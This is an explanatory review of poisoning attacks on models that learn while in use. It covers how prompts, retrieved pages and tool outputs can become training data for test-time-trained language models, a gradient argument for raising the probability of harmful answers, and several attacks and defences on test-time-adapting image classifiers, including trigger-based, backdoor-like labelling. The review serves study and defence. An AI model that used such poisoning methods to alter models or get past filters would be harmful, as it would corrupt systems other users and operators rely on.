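# How untrusted inputs become training data in language models that learn at test time

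## How a model comes to train on its own inputs

In test-time training (TTT), a system updates some of a language model's weights by taking gradient steps on the inputs it receives in use. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Developers normally set the weights during training and don't change them after release. With TTT, training continues during use, so a user's prompt, a web page the model retrieves or the output of a tool it calls can become fine-tuning data.

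Whoever writes the text a model trains on has some influence over its weights. Security researchers call it poisoning when an attacker supplies training data to change a model in a way the attacker wants. Poisoning a language model has usually required access to its training set or to a fine-tuning service that accepts outside examples. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that ordinary chat access is enough when the service trains on what its users type.

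### Context and weights

In ordinary inference the weights stay fixed, and text affects the model's output only through the context, the tokens the model can see while it writes. Attention, the mechanism by which each position in the text draws on earlier positions, carries information from the prompt into the answer. Prompt injections and jailbreaks can work through the context alone. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Once the system clears the context, the next conversation runs on the same weights as before.

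TTT adds a second path. The system measures how badly the model predicted the text it has just read, then changes the weights so that the model would have predicted it better:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the next-token loss

A training step changes the weights W to W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W). The loss ℓ for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient ∇ℓ contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss over a text, called its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text and falls when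 the model trains on it.

The update rule doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it computes gradients the same way for a sentence from the user and a sentence from a hostile web page. A system can treat them differently only in the code that chooses which tokens enter the loss.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces test-time training to locally weighted regression in the 1970s, which fits a fresh model to the nearest neighbours of each test point. In language modelling, it traces the idea to "dynamic evaluation", in which a model keeps training on the text it is being tested on. The paper's own system, TTT-E2E, is a good example to follow step by step because it trains on everything in its context.

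### TTT-E2E step by step

Tandon and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation that long contexts require. Under full attention, the model attends to every earlier token each time it processes a new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E, which they released in December 2025, limits attention to a sliding window of roughly the last 8,000 tokens and uses weight updates to retain information from earlier tokens.

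The system cuts the context into batches of 1K tokens. The model predicts each token in a batch from the tokens before it. The system then averages the gradients of those 1K losses and updates the weights once before the model reads the next batch. One update per token would be closer to the original idea, but those updates cannot run in parallel, and a single odd token can make the gradient explode. The attention window has to be at least as long as a batch because the weights have not yet been updated on the current batch, so attention is the model's only memory of its tokens.

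Only part of the model changes at test time. A Transformer, the standard architecture, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that moves information between positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately. TTT-E2E updates MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks and freezes the rest, because updating attention, embedding or normalization layers made the main training unstable. In a 24-block model with 760 million parameters, updating the last one or three blocks left too little storage for long contexts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve did no better. Each updated block also contains a second MLP that stays fixed at test time to preserve knowledge from pre-training. A hostile passage can therefore change only a fraction of the network, but the model uses that fraction to compute every token it writes.

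The starting weights come from meta-learning, which is training a model to be a good learner. For each training sequence, the developers run the test-time updates (the inner loop), record the losses, and then adjust the starting weights so that those losses would have been lower (the outer loop). This requires taking gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues tested the method on a toy Transformer with all its attention layers removed, which left it with access to only one previous token. Test-time updates brought this model close to one with full attention when it started from meta-learned weights, but helped only slightly when it started from conventionally trained ones. This is bad for security because the outer loop selects weights that learn quickly from whatever the context holds, and the objective contains no penalty for learning quickly from hostile text.

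Suppose that a user gives such a model a 128K-token context that includes a 20K-token document from an attacker. The model takes about 128 steps while reading, and about 20 of them, nearly a sixth, train on the document. If the document starts in the middle of a batch, the attacker's text fills 19 batches and shares two more with the surrounding text. If the document comes early in the context, no layer can attend directly to any part of it once the model has read 8K tokens past its end. But the effects of the 20 steps stay in the weights until the end of the sequence, when the system resets them to their meta-learned values.

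TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. Each time the model has written a batch of 1K tokens, the system takes a training step on them, and the model continues with the updated weights. A 5K-token answer therefore adds four updates that can affect the rest of the answer and a fifth that can affect whatever follows it. If the hostile document has already influenced the answer, these updates could reinforce that influence. This is an inference from the design. Tandon and colleagues were testing whether self-training degrades long outputs, and in a limited test of 8K generated tokens they found that it did not.

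In Tandon and colleagues' language-modelling tests, TTT-E2E, with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, kept its lead over full attention in test loss as contexts grew to 128K tokens, and it read a context of that length 2.7 times faster. It was poor at exact recall, retrieving a pass-key buried in 128K tokens of other text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention. The updates seem to keep the general drift of a text and lose its isolated details. If so, one planted sentence would be a weak attack, and a long document with a consistent slant would be a stronger one. Tandon and colleagues did not test this, and they used base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to refuse.

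### Memories, states and adapters

*Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups TTT-E2E with Titans, Nested Learning and In-Place TTT under "optimization-based writing", which covers designs that store information by minimizing an explicit objective, in these cases while the model is in use. Titans, from Google, adds a separate memory module whose weights change as text comes in, and they change more when the text is more surprising. The survey lists the main risks of optimization-based writing as drift, instability and objective mismatch, which are engineering failures, and does not include hostile input among them.

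The line between changing the context and changing the weights is not always sharp. Some models replace attention's growing store of past tokens with a fixed-size table of numbers, the recurrent state, which they revise at every token. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that several common revision rules are equivalent to gradient steps. In a Delta Network, for instance, the state S is a matrix that should turn a key vector k into a value vector v, and the update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between Sᵀk and v. In this sense, many models already train on their inputs in every forward pass. However, the state learns an internal association between keys and values, whereas TTT-E2E learns to predict the text itself. The state is also normally discarded at the end of the sequence, while updated weights persist unless the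 operator resets them.

A model may update its weights on an input without learning anything useful or harmful from it. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans, which had no official code. To test the updates in isolation, they froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen layers kept feeding the memory inputs in a form that no longer suited it. Their reimplementation was small, so the result is weak evidence about Google's own version, but it agrees with the TTT-E2E toy experiment. How much a model learns from an update depends heavily on how its developers prepared it.

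For a chat model that is already trained, the usual choice is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the system trains while the base model stays fixed. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W in the base model and trains only B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Because adapters are so small, each session can have its own, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

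Feng and colleagues analyse a service of this kind. The model answers the user's query with the current adapter, and the service then takes a training step on the query, so each query changes only the answers to later ones. TTT-E2E instead reads and trains first, then answers. The service's update rule comes from TLM (Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models), which gives more weight to queries that the model predicts poorly. A query whose average loss is one unit higher counts about 2.7 times as much, so users who want to change the adapter have a reason to write unusual queries.

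### Four training signals, and who writes the text

All the examples so far compute the loss on text as it arrives. Systems that learn in use have at least three other sources of training signal, and the attacker's position differs in each.

The first source of training data is the input text itself, which methods such as TTT-E2E and TLM train on by next-token prediction. This is attractive because it requires no labels, but it also means that any text an attacker puts in the input becomes a training target. The exposure depends on which text the system trains on. TTT-E2E trains on the whole context, including retrieved pages, whereas the service modeled by Feng and colleagues trains only on user queries, excluding even the model's replies.

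A system can also train on supplied examples, which are pairs of questions and answers that show the task. Tandon and colleagues cite work on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which the system makes variations of the few solved examples that come with a puzzle and fine-tunes on them before it attempts the unsolved one. Other systems fetch similar items from the original training set. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) treats few-shot examples, like the prompt itself, as an ordinary kind of adaptation data. Its method returns the model to its original weights after each answer. An attacker who supplies examples controls both the questions and the answers, so this is the most direct of the four routes and the closest to older fine-tuning attacks.

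In the third kind, the system computes a reward from the model's own answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has the model answer an unlabelled question many times, takes the most common answer as correct, and updates the weights to make answers that agree with it more likely. An attacker can write the question but not the answers the model learns from. The training can still reinforce harmful behaviour because the reward measures only agreement. If most of the sampled answers to a harmful question comply, the system rewards compliance. The questions also come in a shared stream, so one person's question can train the model that answers another's.

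The last source is data that the model writes for itself. In SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it (described briefly in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Such data, or training settings that a model chooses after reading an input, are called self-edits. Google's "sleep" method has a similar stage. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model moves what it learned in use into longer-lasting weights during a scheduled offline phase, then generates synthetic samples, filters them and fine-tunes on the rest. With self-written data, an outsider's words reach the weights only after the model has restated them, which may weaken an attack or may turn a hostile document into clean, confident training sentences.

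The people who can write into each signal are not always the user:

| Training signal | User | Web page or retrieved document | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text | Writes the training text directly | Writes it directly if the system trains on the whole context | Same as for a web page |
| Supplied examples | Writes questions and answers | Only if the system collects examples from pages | Only if the system reuses logged results as examples |
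| Reward from the model's answers | Writes the question only | Can sway the answers if the model reads the page first | Can sway the answers, and sets the reward if the tool does the scoring |
| Data the model writes | Supplies the text that the model restates | Supplies the text that the model restates | Supplies the text that the model restates |

The last two columns matter most for agents, programs in which a model browses, reads files and calls tools on a user's behalf. Even when the user is honest, the text used to compute the loss may come from a stranger.

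### When an update favours an answer

Training on a passage makes that passage more likely, but an attacker usually wants the model to answer a later request with a particular answer y that never appeared in the training text. We can use the update rule and a little calculus to work out whether one training step makes y more likely.

Write log p(y; W) for the log-probability of the answer under weights W. For a small step from W to W′, the change in that log-probability is approximately the step multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by the answer's own gradient, and summed:

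log p(y; W′) − log p(y; W) ≈ (W′ − W) · ∇log p(y; W)

The update rule makes W′ − W equal to −η∇ℓ(W). Since ℓ is the negative log-probability of the training text x, that is η∇log p(x; W), averaged over tokens. Substituting gives

change in log p(y) ≈ η ∇log p(x; W) · ∇log p(y; W)

Training on a text makes the answer more likely when the gradients of the text's and the answer's log-probabilities have a positive inner product.

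Take a model with just two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and a harmful answer that currently has a probability of 2%. Let the gradient of its log-probability be (2, 1). Three texts arrive, each on its own:

- Text A has the loss gradient (−3, 1). The step is (0.3, −0.1), and its inner product with (2, 1) is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The log-probability rises by 0.5, which multiplies the probability by 1.65, to about 3.3%.
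- Text B has the loss gradient (1, −2). The step is (−0.1, 0.2), the inner product is zero, and to first order the answer stays at 2%.
- Text C has the loss gradient (2, 1). The step is (−0.2, −0.1), the inner product is −0.5, and the probability falls to about 1.2%.

Texts B and C move the weights by the same distance, about 0.22, but have completely different effects on the answer, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

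Feng and colleagues apply the same expansion to a whole session. They sum one inner product for each turn, holding the conversation history fixed so that the sum captures only the effect that passes through the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, twenty texts like A, one for each batch of the 20K-token document, would add 0.05 each, for a total of 1.0, and raise 2% to about 5.4%. With the original rate of 0.1, the same sum gives 10 and an impossible "probability" of about 440. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to where they began, and a real system recomputes its gradients after each step. Many systems also use an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales each coordinate, so the actual step does not point exactly against the gradient. The first formula still applies if one uses the actual step.

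It is still an open question which texts have gradients that line up with a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues build on the TLM researchers' finding that when the training text is a question and y is its answer, the inner product is rarely negative, provided that the two match in meaning. They infer that training on queries close to a harmful request in both topic and content should make the model more likely to comply with it. Their attack is based on that inference, and it raised success rates on all four models they tried. If the inference is right, an attacker doesn't need to see any gradients, and the poisoned text need not contain an instruction. Prompt injection depends on the model obeying the text, but this attack depends on the text resembling something the attacker wants, so a filter that searches for hidden commands could miss it.

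### Does any public service train this way?

The systems above are research systems. NVIDIA's January 2026 post *Reimagining LLM Memory* presents TTT-E2E as the first sign of a basic solution to long context, and reports that its meta-learning ran 3.4 times slower than standard pre-training at short contexts, where most training happens. Feng and colleagues attacked a service they built themselves from open-weight models. Google's sleep method, which its researchers described in an October 2026 post, is also research, and Search Engine Journal discusses what would follow "if this design ships".

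The memory features in well-known products give the model notes as context instead of training it on them. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Someone can poison these notes too, but deleting the poisoned note undoes the damage.

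A few companies now sell something closer to TTT. Engram (2026), a start-up announced in June with $98 million in funding, trains models on a customer's documents ahead of time so that the models don't have to reread them for each question. It is testing these models with Microsoft inside Microsoft 365. Its first product is an interface through which agents work in large shared workspaces, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, two of Engram's founders say they hope everyone will have their own model that is always training. Another start-up, Trajectory, has opened a platform that collects data on how well a customer's open-source model performs at work and uses it to retrain the model, according to Inc. Russia. Its founders insist on human control over the process.

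Both companies train on usage data or documents in separate runs, rather than taking a gradient step on each request as it arrives. The delay leaves time to check the data, but outsiders may have written some of it, because a shared workspace holds contracts, e-mails and reports from outside the company. None of these accounts describes a consumer chat service that takes gradient steps on each incoming prompt. Such a service could still exist, because providers publish little about how they serve their models, and users would not see a per-session adapter.

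## Image classifiers damaged by malicious test images

Attacks on models that learn while in use began with image classifiers. In test-time adaptation (TTA), the counterpart of TTT in vision, a classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few malicious images could change the labels such a classifier gave to other people's pictures. Feng and colleagues attacked an adapting chat model three years later.

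These experiments are easier to interpret than the ones on language models, where researchers need careful controls to separate the effects of hostile text in the context from its effects on the weights. An image classifier has no context, so if nothing inside it changes, a malicious image can only cause an error on that image. Any errors it causes on other people's images must come from adaptation.

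### How a classifier adapts

Classifiers lose accuracy when test images differ from the ones they were trained on. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, using a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It labelled 93.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 64.8% under heavy artificial fog and 19.2% at very low contrast. Most TTA experiments use images altered in this way, usually from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

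Most TTA methods act on the network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the numbers in one channel of the network, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

output = γ × (input − μ) / σ + β

The network learns γ and β in training, and it normally keeps using the μ and σ it stored then. Fog changes the layer's inputs, so the stored μ and σ no longer match them. The simplest remedy, test-time batch normalisation, recomputes μ and σ from each batch of test images and takes no gradient steps.

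A method called TENT also trains γ and β. It has no correct labels, so it minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when one class has most of the probability. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has 0.33. Each step therefore raises the probability of the class the network already rates most likely. Pseudo-labelling has a similar effect because it trains the network on its own most likely class as if that were the correct label. RPL is a version of pseudo-labelling with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

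Both approaches work as long as most of the guesses are right. Cong and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 85.4% accuracy on foggy images and 84.3% on low-contrast images after TENT had processed 40 batches of 200 images. An operator who turned adaptation off for safety would lose those gains.

### How one user's image changes another's label

Suppose a service collects images from several users into a batch of four, and one channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the layer normalizes the third user's value of 3 to +1.41. If the fourth user instead sends a malicious image whose value is 10, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to 3.54, and the third user's normalized value becomes −0.28. The third user's image is the same, but its signal in this channel has changed sign, and the effect can build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues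 leave out methods that adapt to one image at a time, because these predict each image independently.

The shared statistics μ and σ affect only the images in the batch, so an attacker can use them to harm the other users in that batch. A gradient step also changes γ and β. If the operator keeps these changes indefinitely, which is called a cumulative update, the attacker can also harm later users through the stored weights. TENT saves computation by predicting and adapting in a single pass, so the step it takes on one batch first affects the next batch.

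Only the harm done through stored weights has a close parallel in language models. Transformers usually normalise each token's activations separately, so one user's prompt does not alter the statistics used to normalise another's.

### Attacks inside one batch

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's current weights (a white-box attack) and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker has no access to the training data and does not need to know which TTA method the service runs. The attacker adds malicious images to a batch of 200.

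In the targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong label for one unaltered picture, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the picture that label. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images, or 5% of the batch, succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials across the six TTA methods that Wu and colleagues tested. The attack needed a larger share of malicious images on datasets with smaller pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, ten malicious images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, while forty, or 20% of the batch, succeeded in 83% to 93%. On CIFAR-100-C, forty succeeded in almost every trial.

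A second version of the attack lowers accuracy across the whole batch. With test-time batch normalisation, forty malicious images cut accuracy on the benign images from 89.3% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.5% to 41.6% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, twenty malicious images cut it from 52.2% to 21.0%.

In most experiments, Wu and colleagues designed the malicious images to exploit only the batch statistics and ignored the gradient step. Success rates were highest on test-time batch normalisation, which takes no gradient steps, and only modestly lower on most of the other methods. Test-time batch normalisation carries nothing over between batches, so the next batch is safe unless the attacker contributes to it too. TENT and the pseudo-labelling methods carried their updates from trial to trial, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm remained after the malicious images stopped.

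Most of these malicious images had no limits on their appearance. But when Wu and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range, which is almost invisible, 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 still brought the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C close to 100%. Their white-box assumption, that the attacker can see the model's current weights and the other images in the batch, is harder to defend. A service that continually updates its model does not publish its current weights or show one customer another's pictures. The 2023 figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do through batch statistics.

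Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, drop both assumptions. Their attacker knows the model's original weights, for example from a public release, but not the adapted weights, the TTA method or anyone else's images. Attacks on TTA with this partial knowledge are usually called grey-box attacks. The attacker still needs images in the same batch as the victim's.

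Nguyen and Nguyen's attack also has a narrower aim. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patch on a physical object or a mark in content that a victim's application processes. Only pictures that carry the trigger should get the wrong label, whatever class they belong to, and the labels on other pictures should look normal. Earlier attacks that pushed one class of pictures towards a wrong label tended to mislabel similar benign pictures too, so the wrong label turned up suspiciously often. An operator has no correct labels and cannot measure accuracy directly, but can notice when half of the day's road signs are labelled "go".

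Misleading the classifier on triggered pictures conflicts with leaving its other predictions alone. The gradients for these two goals pointed against each other in 99.9% of the steps in which Nguyen and Nguyen refined the malicious images. They gave priority to misclassification and treated stealth as a constraint. In tests on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, they report success on around 90% of triggered pictures, with prediction statistics close to those of a service under no attack.

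The result resembles a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that attackers usually plant during training, except that here the attacker does not tamper with training. The effect may not last as long as a backdoor. Nguyen and Nguyen measure success with the triggered picture and the malicious images in the same batch, which doesn't show that the trigger would still work later.

### Attacks that work through stored weights

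Cong and colleagues sent poisoned images to the model, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 evaluation images that never shared a batch with the poisoned ones. They restored the model to its poisoned state after each prediction. Any drop in accuracy therefore came from what the model had stored from the poisoned images.

The attacker knows which test-time adaptation (TTA) method the service uses and has a collection of images similar to its training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on these images and uses it to prepare the poisoned ones. The attacker doesn't know the target model's architecture or weights, can't see its outputs and can't control the order in which images arrive.

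The damage depended on how much of the network the method could change. The vision method called test-time training rotates each image and trains the network to recognise the angle, which updates the entire feature extractor. On glass-blurred CIFAR-10 images, 100 poisoned images cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 36.9 points, to 27.0%. TENT changes only the network's batch-normalisation layers, and 40 batches of poisoned images, 8,000 in all, lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. RPL's accuracy fell by 7.7 and 10.1 points. When each image in TENT's stream had a 20% chance of being poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on ordinary images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

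The largest loss from the fewest images was on DUA, a method that takes no gradient steps and instead keeps running averages of μ and σ. Ten poisoned images cut a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%, and the attacker did not even need the substitute model, since noisy images were enough. The averaging rule explains much of this. Each new image gets a weight m in the average:

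new statistic = (1 − m) × old statistic + m × statistic of the new image

In Cong and colleagues' settings, m starts near 0.1 and declines towards 0.005. If ten poisoned images arrive first, they replace about 55% of the statistics the model stored in training. After several hundred clean images have brought m down, ten poisoned ones would replace only about 5%. The first users of a newly started DUA model therefore influence it far more than later users do.

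Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both of the 2023 attacks overstate the danger. They say that Wu and colleagues' attacker could see too much and that Cong and colleagues' attacker sent all the poison before adaptation began, though Cong and colleagues also tested mixed streams. Su and colleagues give their attacker the original weights and the model's answers to the attacker's own images, which the attacker uses to keep a local copy of the model up to date as the real one changes. In their tests on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, poison made with this copy did about as much damage as poison made with the real model's weights.

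By default, Su and colleagues poisoned half of the stream, placing poisoned batches between benign ones. They ran several attacks against each TTA method, including adapted versions of the 2023 attacks. The table gives accuracy on benign images without an attack and under the most damaging of these attacks, for attacks spread evenly through the stream. The accuracies are converted from their reported error rates. The first row is the frozen control, the same model with adaptation switched off.

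| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.2% | 53.8% | 17.9% |
| TENT | 80.3% → 26.1% | 39.8% → 7.9% | 36.5% → 22.0% |
| RPL | 79.0% → 27.6% | 52.9% → 8.3% | not tested |
| EATA | 82.0% → 54.8% | 67.8% → 52.7% | not tested |
| TTAC | 82.6% → 66.0% | 68.1% → 59.3% | not tested |
| SAR | 81.1% → 73.2% | 68.4% → 43.9% | 38.7% → 27.4% |
| CoTTA | 83.5% → 81.7% | 67.9% → 67.2% | 37.0% → 31.2% |
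| ROID | 83.6% → 80.9% | 70.9% → 67.7% | 46.6% → 40.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are more robust than researchers had believed, and their results for CoTTA and ROID support this. Both methods average or restore weights in ways that slow the model's drift. But on the two CIFAR collections, attacks left TENT and RPL far less accurate than a frozen model, one that never adapts. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT did worse than the frozen model even without an attack, because its own errors had accumulated. On ImageNet-C, every method still beat the frozen model under attack, though the frozen model was right less than a fifth of the time.

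The protocol limits what the attacker knows more strictly than how the images look. It allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of its range, nearly ten times the limit that Wu and colleagues used for almost invisible changes. An operator who looked at the images would probably notice the changes. Few attackers could supply half of a busy service's traffic.

Rifat and colleagues added another grey-box attack, FCA, in 2025. According to Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison of threat models, the FCA attacker also starts from the original weights without seeing other users' images, and can target either the model's overall accuracy or one class.

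An attacker may not need to alter any pixels. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) studies models that adapt continually and keep every update. The attacker sees only the model's answers (a black-box attack), uses a set of labelled images to find ones the model gets wrong, and submits those images again. Many recent TTA methods train on randomly altered copies of each image, using the model's own guess as the label. Each repetition therefore teaches the model its mistake over a wider range of images and moves the boundary between the two classes. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, predictions collapsed onto a single class only when the attacker resubmitted misclassified images and the method trained on altered copies.

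The attack ran for 500 rounds against seven real methods, with batches of 64 images. Accuracy, averaged over classes and converted from the reported error rates, fell most on CIFAR-100-C, where ROID went from 71.2% to 52.7% and TRIBE from 63.9% to 43.1%. All seven methods finished below the frozen model's 60.6% on that dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, every method under attack still scored well above the frozen model's 27.1%. PeTTA, which the same researchers had built for long deployments, fell from 66.2% to 53.0%. On ImageNet-C most losses were small, and the largest was 7 points.

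CoTTA was again the most resistant, with losses of 1 to 3 points. Hoang and colleagues also call EATA resilient because it does not train on altered copies, but EATA lost 13 points on CIFAR-100-C, so their explanation is incomplete. The attacker has to keep submitting images for a long time. Still, a customer who keeps resubmitting a photograph because the answer is wrong would do the same thing on a small scale, without meaning any harm.

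### Whether accuracy comes back on clean images

Cong and colleagues tested recovery by sending clean images after the poisoned ones. With DUA on glass-blurred pictures, 500 clean images brought a ResNet-18's accuracy back to 66.6% after 50 poisoned images and to 66.2% after 500. Both scores are above the frozen model's 58.1%, so the benefit of adapting had also returned. After 20 poisoned images, 100 clean ones brought accuracy most of the way back, to 64.5%. They found the same general pattern with the other three methods and concede that recovery "is inevitable for our attacks".

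For DUA, this follows from the averaging rule. Once m has settled at 0.005, 500 clean images leave about 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 8%, of the statistics the model held when the poisoning stopped. In the case with 20 poisoned images and 100 clean ones, nearly 40% would remain. The same rule makes the order of the images matter. When 500 clean images came first and 500 poisoned ones second, accuracy ended at 44.4%, well below the frozen model, so earlier clean images give a DUA model little protection against a long attack.

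Gradient-based methods don't have this built-in forgetting, so they recover only if training on clean images happens to push the weights back. Cong and colleagues made this as likely as possible by using clean images with the same kind of corruption as the evaluation images. In their separate test without poison, adapting models to one kind of corruption raised accuracy on another kind in some cases and lowered it in others. A real service with mixed traffic might therefore recover more slowly than the models in their experiment did.

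Some of Su and colleagues' results also point to longer-lasting damage. They compared poison spread evenly through the stream with the same amount concentrated in a short period. The concentrated poison did slightly more harm to TENT on CIFAR-10-C, leaving it at 25.1% accuracy on benign images. If clean batches repaired TENT quickly, a short burst should have done less harm than a steady supply. The evidence is indirect because the reported accuracy is an average over all benign images, not just those that arrived after the burst.

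Hoang and colleagues go further, saying that a collapsed model, one that has stopped predicting some classes altogether, cannot recover unless the operator resets all its weights. A plausible reason is that the model learns from its own guesses, so it gives clean pictures of a missing class the wrong pseudo-label, and training on them reinforces the collapse. Hoang and colleagues did not test this by sending clean images after their attack, and the accuracy losses they measured on real methods mostly fall short of total collapse. It isn't known how much damage an attacker must do before ordinary traffic makes one of these models worse instead of repairing it.

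## Defences for adapting image classifiers, and attackers who know them

Because a poisoned classifier may not recover on ordinary traffic, researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage as it happens. Some defences protect the batch statistics μ and σ, through which one user's image can change the label the classifier gives another user's image. Others restrict the gradient steps, through which an attack can harm later batches.

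Wu and colleagues tested the first defences alongside their attack. One defence mixed 60% of the statistics stored in training, which no test image can alter, with 40% of the test batch's own. The other used only the stored statistics in the last few normalisation layers, where malicious images cause the largest distortions. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, the two together cut the targeted attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points, to about half, with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker could raise the rate again by sending more images. Starting from a network trained to resist altered images helped against 8 malicious images, but attacks with 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

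### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, changed the statistic itself. In each normalisation layer, their method subtracts the median of the batch's activations instead of the mean:

η = median of the activations

ρ² = mean of (activation − η)²

Suppose one channel has the activations 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the 9 comes from a malicious image. The mean is 2.6 and the median is 1. If the attacker raises the 9 to 99, the mean increases to 20.6 and the median stays at 1. The attacker has to supply three of the five values to change the median.

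Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean any distance, but an attacker with less than half of the batch cannot push the median outside the range of the benign values. The attacker can still move it within that range. If 40 of 200 images are malicious and all their activations lie above the benign ones, the median falls at about the 62nd percentile of the benign values instead of the 50th. With 80 malicious images, it falls at about the 83rd. On CIFAR-10-C, the success rate of targeted attacks on MedBN also rose with the number of malicious images, from 7% with 10 in 200 to 19% with 40 and 38% with 80. Against the ordinary mean, the rates were 22%, 84% and 99%.

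MedBN has a weak point in ρ, which is still an average. Take the activations 0, 1, 1, 2 and 9, which have the same mean and median as before. Without the malicious 9, ordinary normalisation turns the benign 2 into +1.41. With the 9, ordinary normalisation gives −0.18, while MedBN gives +0.28, which has the right sign but is only a fifth of the original size. If the 9 becomes 99, MedBN gives +0.02.

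Park and colleagues tried to close this gap by replacing ρ with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from η. In the example, the MAD is 1 whether the attacker sends 9 or 99, so the benign 2 becomes +1. The table compares all three versions of test-time batch normalisation under an attack meant to lower accuracy across the whole batch. The attacker supplied 40 of every 200 images on the CIFAR collections and 20 of every 200 on ImageNet-C, and these could look like anything. Each cell gives accuracy on benign images, first without the attack and then with it, converted from Park and colleagues' error rates.

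| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 85.1% → 69.0% | 59.9% → 40.2% | 33.4% → 18.5% |
| MedBN | 84.8% → 77.7% | 59.2% → 51.5% | 30.5% → 30.3% |
| Median and MAD | 81.6% → 76.5% | 53.9% → 46.6% | 14.9% → 15.0% |

MedBN lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on the CIFAR collections and by about three points on ImageNet-C. MAD lowered it far more. On ImageNet-C, it left the ResNet-50 with an accuracy below the 17.9% that a ResNet-50 scored without adapting in Su and colleagues' tests. MAD was the strongest defence only against targeted attacks, cutting their success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 3%, compared with 19% for MedBN.

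MedBN protects only the normalization statistics, so TENT still trains γ and β on malicious images. With 40 malicious images in every batch of CIFAR-10-C, TENT scored 74.2% with MedBN and 64.3% without it. MedBN also protected small batches less well. When a fifth of the images were malicious, targeted attacks on CIFAR-100-C succeeded in 3% of trials with batches of 200 and 13% with batches of 16.

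### Rejecting uncertain or unusual images

Some adaptation methods skip images that the network is unsure about, because its guesses on them are often wrong and produce large updates. EATA drops images whose predictions have high entropy, and SoTTA drops those whose most likely class has a low probability. With an entropy limit of 0.5, for example, a filter would reject a prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog but accept one of 90% cat and 10% dog, even if the image showed a dog.

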